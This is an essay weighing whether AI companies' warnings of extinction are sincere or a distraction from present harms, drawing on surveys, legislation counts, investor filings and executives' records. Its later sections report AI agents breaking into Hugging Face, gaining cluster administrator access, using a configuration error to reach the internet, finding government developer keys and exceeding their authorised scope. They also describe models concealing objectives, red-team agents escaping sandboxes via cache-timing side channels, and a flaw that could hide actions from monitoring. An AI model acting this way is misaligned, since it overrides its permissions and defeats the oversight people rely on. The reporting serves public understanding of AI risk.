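The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about present harms. In Study 1, they raised concern about those harms. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

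The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi asked about impact again in Study 3, with more people, and found a small rise that could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A smaller distraction effect is still possible.

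A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites this research as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, although the paper's title and the post in which Hoes announced the paper are equally categorical. She was more careful in comments quoted by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

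The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A participant can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a fixed budget. A newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software. The experiments could not detect this kind of displacement because no participant had to choose which subject to cover, fund or regulate.

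The evidence on funding is thin. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research, but don't show that any of it would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance. On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. Those organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

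### The premises of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, frames public debate around future risks, and leads to laws aimed at future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge of the argument.

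The paper is still right that nobody has shown a link between the warnings and investment. It adds that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. It accepts that people who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but argues that executives' influence comes from money and position, which they would have anyway. That seems right, although talk of extinction may give executives an extra claim to expertise.

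They are less convincing about how companies frame the debate. Their main example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Google could hardly have ignored that scandal, so the example doesn't show what companies choose to talk about. By 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were regularly discussing self-improving AI, but they were also disclosing break-ins by existing models, and a break-in is a present harm by any ordinary definition.

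The paper cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as evidence about politicians. In 2024 he signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. The contrast is weaker now because he signed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk, a year later.

The second premise depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, since rules for today's systems may also reduce the chance of a later catastrophe. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but could do little to stop an AI that resists human control, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose which problem to work on.

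Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the same point in Undark in 2023. He wrote that "money and attention are finite" and noted that the extinction statement itself called for "priority". Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, argued that it would be reckless either to consider only present harms or to ignore them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Both can be right. Some trade-off is likely, but nobody has measured its size.

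### What lawmakers have worked on

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful count of what American lawmakers and officials write about. It covers 684 federal documents on AI, proposed or enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A document could count under more than one risk.

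| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

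Discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and privacy almost five times as often. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also get considerable attention, but the rogue AI described in extinction warnings clearly does not dominate the federal agenda.

The critics have a better case on the environment and labour. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect telling people to "look over here" and never mind "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported. Federal documents do neglect both subjects, but they mention rogue AI just as rarely, so it can't have taken much space from either. Hung and colleagues suggest instead that social and environmental harms are neglected because they involve disputes over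 values and over who should get what, and because many parties have to agree.

The counts have limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, classified the documents, and MIT, whose project produced the classifications, warns that such software tends to overstate how much a document covers. A bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. The counts also leave out general laws on matters like discrimination and fraud, which apply to AI without mentioning it. Most importantly for this argument, the counts combine six years, so they can't show whether present harms received less attention after the warnings of 2023.

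Laws and policies on present harms both advanced and retreated while the warnings grew. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The clearest retreat came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. His administration was not preoccupied with extinction, however, and he later called the companies' concerns a hoax. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

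Kayser-Bril's best example is the European Commission. Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

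The speech shows that a warning can reach a powerful politician quickly. But the AI Act still became law the following year with its rules on present harms, including duties for software that screens job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Supporters of the delay mostly cited costs to business and late technical standards, so it is hard to attribute the delay to fear of extinction.

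Some lawmakers have accepted the distraction argument. The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel in 2026 called "The Existential Threat of AI". In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised the panel as a descent into doomerism.

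### Whether companies intend it

The evidence that companies set out to distract people is mostly circumstantial. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He also says Musk did something similar in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for high-speed rail in California. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably saw how well the story of existential risk worked and pushed ahead with it, but he doesn't claim to have found a plan.

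Whittaker's account doesn't depend on a plan either. When Fritz (2024) asked her about Sam Altman in *Intelligence as Concentration of Power*, she declined to say whether he truly fears superintelligence. She argued that companies advertise a terrifying future technology but ask regulators to consider their existing products separately from it. OpenAI's 2022 lobbying in Brussels over GPT-3 fits the second part of that description. But it came before the wave of public warnings in 2023, so the company evidently didn't need such warnings to resist rules on its existing products.

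Deliberate distraction would also be a risky strategy. Swoboda and colleagues think frightening people about AI would probably lead to more regulation of current systems. A company that wanted to keep its chatbot unregulated might do better to describe it as ordinary software.

### Hypothetical catastrophes and actual lawsuits

Calo thinks most of those who signed the extinction statement are genuinely worried, but he argues that it takes "far less sacrifice" to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to fix immediate harms. A company can say that AI might kill everyone without owing anybody money, but if it admits that its product injured a particular person, that person can use the admission in court.

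Technology companies respond very differently to claims of actual injury. Kayser-Bril reports on a court case in which Meta and YouTube were accused of designing their products to be addictive. In March 2026, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. The contrast applies better to YouTube than to Meta, whose leaders have rarely warned of extinction. YouTube belongs to Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

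That case concerned social media, but OpenAI has taken a similar position on ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot, and his parents sued the company in 2025. OpenAI responded that November, denying responsibility and saying he had misused the product.

The contrast between companies' warnings of extinction and their defenses in court supports part of the critics' argument, even if nobody planned a distraction. Developers volunteer the admissions that hurt them least, and people who want compensation have to fight for the others. Still, a company can sincerely fear extinction while defending itself in court, and it may be right about a particular case. A critic quoted by Common Dreams in 2026 argued that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action is "serious enough to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and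 accountability" from the companies.

Anthropic's record on liability is mixed. Amodei's November 2026 proposals would keep developers liable for harm, but earlier that year Anthropic, like OpenAI, backed SB 813, a California bill that originally offered certified developers some protection in court.

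## The case for sincerity: earlier statements, outside experts and investor filings

A company can choose the admissions that hurt it least and still believe them. Outsiders can check whether its leaders are sincere by looking at what those leaders said before they could get rich from AI, whether people with no financial stake in AI agree, and whether the company gives investors the same warnings it gives the public.

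### What Amodei said before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, who didn't yet work in the technology industry, joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others to discuss how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Alexander cites the 62-page record as the earliest evidence of Amodei's concern. OpenAI was founded two years later and Anthropic eight, so Amodei can't have been advertising either. The discussion shows that he took the danger seriously enough to argue about it at length, but it is weaker evidence of how probable he thought it was, since people also plan for disasters they consider unlikely.

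By July 2017 he was working at OpenAI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team with Paul Christiano that a third person was about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. He asked for much the same thing in September 2026. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, but it needed donors, and its best-known donor, Elon Musk, was afraid of AI.

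That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Hedley gave a presentation suggesting that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Hedley was speaking from memory years later, but if he is right, OpenAI discussed a catastrophic race in private, and Brockman thought Hedley's proposal was bad for business.

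This history weakens Yann LeCun's claim that Amodei has been hyping the dangers since GPT-2 to get open models banned. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, more than five years after the discussion with Yudkowsky. Amodei may have used his fear strategically later, but he didn't invent it for that purpose.

Shane Legg also warned of the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. He wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that preparing for it in advance might avert disaster.

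In October 2024, when Anthropic still depended on raising money from investors, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how much good AI could do. By January 2026, he was writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. If he thought fear attracted investors, an optimistic essay was an odd choice in 2024. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would reply that optimistic and alarming predictions both promote AI by making it seem powerful.

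Dario Amodei said in an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that as AI grew more powerful he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". More powerful AI would be a good reason to change his tone, but his estimate of the danger has hardly moved. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023 and at 25% in September 2025, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported. He may think the danger is closer but no more likely, or the number may always have been just a rough way of saying he was worried.

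In November 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded to people who accused him of exaggerating for business reasons. He said outsiders could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. "We're not always gonna be right," he added, "but we're calling it as best we can."

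### Altman from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called on governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that slowed down the bad guys and sped up the good guys. OpenAI was not founded until that December, so he wanted regulation before he had an AI company, although he already wanted it to favour some developers over others.

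Altman's early record is less convincing than Amodei's because his warnings came so close to OpenAI's founding. By June 2015 he was already helping to set it up, and he joked that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was also seeking support from Musk, who alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Altman had exploited Musk's fear of AI to get it. Musk now owns a competitor, so his accusation calls for the same caution as Altman's denials.

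Altman was still alarmed in early 2023, when he described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". In May he asked the Senate to license the most capable models and signed the extinction statement. In November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside it named was disruption to jobs. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

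In June 2025 he still wrote that the first step towards a good future was to solve the alignment problem, and a person can fear AI while also fearing that American rules would let China win. But no published safety result seems to explain why a licence was a good idea in 2023 and a disaster two years later, when the models were more capable. Self-interest explains the change better than evidence does, because OpenAI had grown much bigger and Washington had a new president who disliked regulation.

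The evidence explains more of what he said in 2026. In April he dismissed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". In July OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September he agreed that AI development should be slower. He also signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its share sale while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The break-in gave him a good reason to change his mind, but the Senate had opened an inquiry into it by then, so agreeing to slow down may also have been good politics.

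### The AI Impacts survey

If many researchers with nothing to sell are also worried about AI, the executives' warnings don't need a commercial explanation. But outsiders' views can't prove that Altman or Amodei is sincere, because executives could repeat other people's fears without sharing them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and Alexander says most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

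The question also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as machines taking control and keeping people alive without any power over their own future. The wording of such questions also affects the answers. In the group's previous survey, in 2023, the median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general and 10% when it specified that humans had failed to control the AI. The 72% figure is even less specific, since someone may want more safety research just because chatbots give bad medical advice.

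About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey answered it, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. So we can't be confident that half of all AI researchers share the view of half the respondents. But the survey does show that hundreds of researchers take the danger seriously, and most of them don't sell AI models. This is enough to refute the idea that only companies believe in the danger.

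Alexander goes further, saying people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. This is only his impression, since he gives no figure for company employees to compare with the survey.

### Researchers who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, began campaigning the same year. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years, so Alexander's statement that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company is misleading about him. Hinton didn't sacrifice much by leaving, since he was 75 and said he was ready to retire. But he had helped invent the technology, and he gained nothing obvious by telling people it might kill them. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, though Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

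Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so he did not lose the money. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

Alexander estimates that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had been there for only four months, so he presumably had yet to earn most of those shares. Still, few people would give up that much money for a belief they don't hold.

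People who leave can gain an audience, and Coxon gained a very large one. A columnist at Fortune (2026) wrote that his message had reached her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, and that one of them had asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse. She also complained that he had offered no evidence for what he said.

Public resignations also overrepresent worried insiders, because someone who leaves an AI company thinking everything is fine has no reason to write a post about it. The three who left show that some insiders' fears were sincere, but not how common those fears are.

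### A shared source

Critics can also object that many of these witnesses know each other or got their ideas from the same people. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, argues that AI researchers' fears are real and go back to the mid-2000s, with Yudkowsky as the central figure. Newport, who is less sympathetic, thinks a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology has shaped Altman, Amodei and many of their employees, and that they see themselves as something like prophets.

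Many of these people have close personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the 2013 discussion with Amodei and Yudkowsky, later married Amodei's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder, and joined the company. AI Impacts began as a project at Yudkowsky's research institute. Christiano, who put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, worked with Amodei at OpenAI and has since joined a developer's board. Alexander wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe, with Kokotajlo and others.

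Warnings from several experts can be much weaker evidence if they share a source. Suppose a listener gives the danger a 10% chance, and five experts warn about it, each of whom is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real. If the experts reached their views separately, the listener should double the odds five times, which raises the chance from 10% to 78%. If all five adopted one writer's view, the listener should count their warnings as one and double the odds only once, which raises the chance to 18%.

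The witnesses fall between these extremes. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and became alarmed only around 2023, after seeing what language models could do. Many of the academics in the survey probably have no connection to Yudkowsky's circle, though by 2024 nearly all of them would have heard its arguments.

The objection weakens the case that the danger is real, but it makes the executives' sincerity more plausible, because people who absorb a frightening idea from their friends usually believe it. If Newport is right that the executives see themselves as prophets, they mean what they say, though they may be badly mistaken.

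### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 lets outsiders compare what the company told investors with what its people had told the public. Its risk section runs 93 pages, or 28% of the document. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

| Subject | What Anthropic's people told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
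|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, and Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within ten years | There are concerns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI agents acting alone | Amodei said a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
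| Keeping AI under control | Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence | The company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" |

Anthropic's statements to investors are milder, especially on extinction. The sentence about humanity contains no probability or date and doesn't present Anthropic as the source of the danger. The company attributes the warning to unnamed people with "concerns", though it admits that some of them are "within our organization", as Nolan reported. In a second sentence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic says that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly". It adds that it tries to reduce such risks but can't assure investors that it will succeed.

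Other passages are more concrete. Nolan reported that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work. The company also disclosed that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that a model could pass on to its successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

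### Why companies list every risk

The length of a risk section is weak evidence of what a company believes. US securities law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the S-1 contained a false statement about something important or left out something it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares. A company may therefore have to pay investors if it leaves out a danger that materialises, and it loses almost nothing by listing one that doesn't. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

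Before the filing became public, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with almost no consequences, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a legal document on the subject. But the law mainly punishes companies for hiding danger, so an S-1 is a much better test of a company's reassurances than of its warnings. Executives who privately thought extinction was a silly idea might still include the sentence, because if they left it out, investors could quote their own public warnings against them in court.

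Specific statements are more informative. When Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, it makes a factual claim about its own products that would be risky to invent and that customers may not like. The law also discourages companies from being vague about things that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for allegedly describing security problems as a future possibility when it already knew of one.

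### How other companies describe AI risk

Most companies are much vaguer than Anthropic. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings, the annual reports that public companies must file with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the latest year, 26% of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, which suggests that companies need little reason to list a risk.

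The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. The companies wrote most about lawsuits, regulation and falling behind competitors. When the technology firms mentioned harm to society, they often blamed other people's misuse of AI. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

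These filings are older than Anthropic's, and AI changed a great deal between 2024 and late 2026, but a newer study suggests that the pattern lasted until at least early 2026. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined annual reports, websites and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company across the sample acknowledged dangerous capabilities or the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. The group of general-purpose developers is probably small, and excludes companies that weren't listed at the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

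Anthropic discussed all three of these neglected dangers in its S-1. The law can't be the whole reason, because Google and Meta are subject to similar rules and had said much less. The simplest explanation is that people at Anthropic really do worry about these dangers. The company's lawyers may also have been more cautious because it had talked about the dangers for years.

### Whether Anthropic played the danger down

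The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had understated the danger "quite a lot". He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

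He is right about the sentence on extinction, which is much weaker than what Hubinger and Amodei had said in public. The founders' letter to shareholders is mild too. They write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", which could be said of many ordinary tools.

He is less convincing about the rest. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says existential risk is mentioned repeatedly, and a normal company doesn't tell investors that its products may be hiding their objectives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic itself as promising a "different approach from that of a typical company". Anthropic does usually describe these dangers as threats to its business, but a risk section is supposed to do that.

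The milder wording may not have been specific to investors, either. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz had already made a similar complaint about Amodei's public essay. He summarized it as saying that AI might kill everyone, but that people should be careful not to say so too plainly. If Mowshowitz also finds Amodei's public writing too mild, the S-1 is weak evidence that Anthropic tells its investors something different.

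If Mowshowitz is right, his complaint also weakens critics' claim that the talk of extinction is meant for investors. A company that expected such talk to sell shares would be unlikely to bury it in a cautious sentence. The critics can reply that lawyers controlled the wording and that investors had already read the essays. But at least one investment analyst saw the disclosures as a reason for doubt. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised questions about whether Anthropic could keep growing.

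On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It also warned them that this same process could outrun its ability to test new models.

### Is the corporate plot "clearly false"?

Alexander says it is "clearly false" that the companies' warnings are marketing, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. He is right if he means that the companies didn't invent the danger. Yudkowsky was writing about it before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and hundreds of researchers outside the companies take it seriously. Alexander's evidence also makes it very hard to believe that Amodei adopted his fear to sell Claude.

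But many critics, including Serazio, Sacks and Kayser-Bril, object instead to the effects of the warnings, or to how companies used a fear that already existed. Amodei's views in 2013 don't refute either complaint.

Finally, Alexander argues that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. Frightening the public does seem a bad way to sell software, but companies do adopt bad strategies. Altman evidently found this one plausible, since he accused Anthropic of it.

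Even a sincere company has to decide when to warn and how strongly. Anthropic let Hubinger talk about a 10% chance of extinction in September and gave investors a sentence without a number in October. Both statements may be honest, but somebody chose the second with a share sale in mind. Altman has varied his message more, calling AI the greatest threat to humanity and also saying that everything is going to be great. His 2015 blog posts suggest that he once believed the first claim, but they can't explain why he made the second.

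## What developers have given up for safety, and what they have not

Altman has said such different things about AI that his company's conduct may be a better guide to what he believes. Many critics think the whole industry's conduct shows that its warnings are insincere, because AI executives would stop if they really believed that their work might kill everyone.

### The argument that believers would stop

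The argument has three premises:

1. Executives say there is a serious chance that AI of the kind they build will kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believed this about their own work would stop doing it.
3. The executives have not stopped.

The critics conclude that the executives don't believe it. Newport's comparison with Ford is one version of this argument.

The second premise is the weak one. If one AI company closes, the others will carry on, and the owners of the closed company may think the others are more careless. Amodei argues roughly this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

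StanislavKrym (2026) posted part of that essay on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the reply with hypothetical figures. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then be taking a 20% risk of disaster, but stopping alone would make the world less safe.

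These figures assume that Anthropic will get there first if it stays in the race. If it has only a one-in-three chance of that, staying gives the world a 67% chance of a good outcome (a third of 80% plus two-thirds of 60%), which is 7 points better than leaving. But Anthropic's presence may also make everyone hurry, and if that lowers each company's chance of success by more than about 7 points, the world would be better off without Anthropic. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's precautions are still woefully inadequate and so don't justify drawing its rivals into a faster race.

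The reply also depends on rivals ignoring a company that stopped. A short story posted online, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, describes the opposite outcome, in which Anthropic halts, loses perhaps $150 billion to $250 billion in value, and the whole world starts asking why. A participant in the online debate *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubted that an earlier halt would have made anyone safer, and thought one would work better later, when more researchers at other companies were worried. Nobody can test either prediction unless a company stops.

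In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused a deal and raced ahead, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. He therefore accepts that a rival is sometimes a reason to continue, even though he thinks Amodei is far too optimistic.

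So a company's failure to stop developing AI is poor evidence that its leaders don't believe their warnings. But a company can use competition to excuse almost anything, since it can say it has to catch up when it is behind and protect its lead when it is ahead.

A company's conduct can help show whether careless rivals are its real reason for continuing to develop AI or just an excuse. A company that continues only because of them should go no faster than it must to keep up, and should slow down if its lead grows. It should take any precaution it can without losing the race, and support laws that bind every developer, including itself. It should also say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether that evidence has appeared.

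Four questions help grade what the companies did in 2026: whether the act was voluntary, what the company gave up, whether it could reverse the act, and whether a company that only wanted to look careful would have done the same. The last question matters most, as it does for any costly signal.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause was partial, since smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused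 AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and six days later the company began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

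No regulator ordered the August pause, but OpenAI had strong selfish reasons for it. The agents had disabled part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its clusters. Any company would want to fix that, even if its executives dismissed the risk of human extinction. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its models than that its leaders fear extinction.

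The September pause had two possible triggers. The first was OpenAI's discovery on 20 September that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second was several incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had behaved in "unexpected ways" on US government websites. OpenAI said on Friday 25 September that it was investigating these incidents, a few hours before the public learned of the pause. In one of them, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, agents found developer keys to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information. OpenAI said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

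OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The announcement came 22 days after training resumed, whereas OpenAI had announced the pause itself within five days. The delay may only mean that the technical report took time to write, but for three weeks the public could have given OpenAI credit for a pause that was already over.

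OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, reported in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, with stored copies of web pages.

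A company interested only in appearances could have waited 11 days and changed nothing. Outsiders can check at least one result. The tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the Brotli project has published a record of it. Other repairs are harder to confirm. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

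### GPT-6.1 Astra and the postponed share sale

In late September, just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the new model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

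OpenAI voluntarily gave up whatever the model would have earned, but the loss was probably modest. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and in June Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model about every four to six weeks. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a second public break-in would have been very expensive. It can still release the model, or a corrected version, later.

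Altman's postponement of OpenAI's share sale is harder to interpret. He had linked it to safety, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) says only that he ruled out a sale in 2026 amid widespread doubts about an AI bubble. A company worried about its share price would also have waited, and could have cited safety because it sounded better. The delay may have cost OpenAI a lot of money if investors' enthusiasm fades, or nothing if the price rises before it sells.

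### Anthropic's pauses

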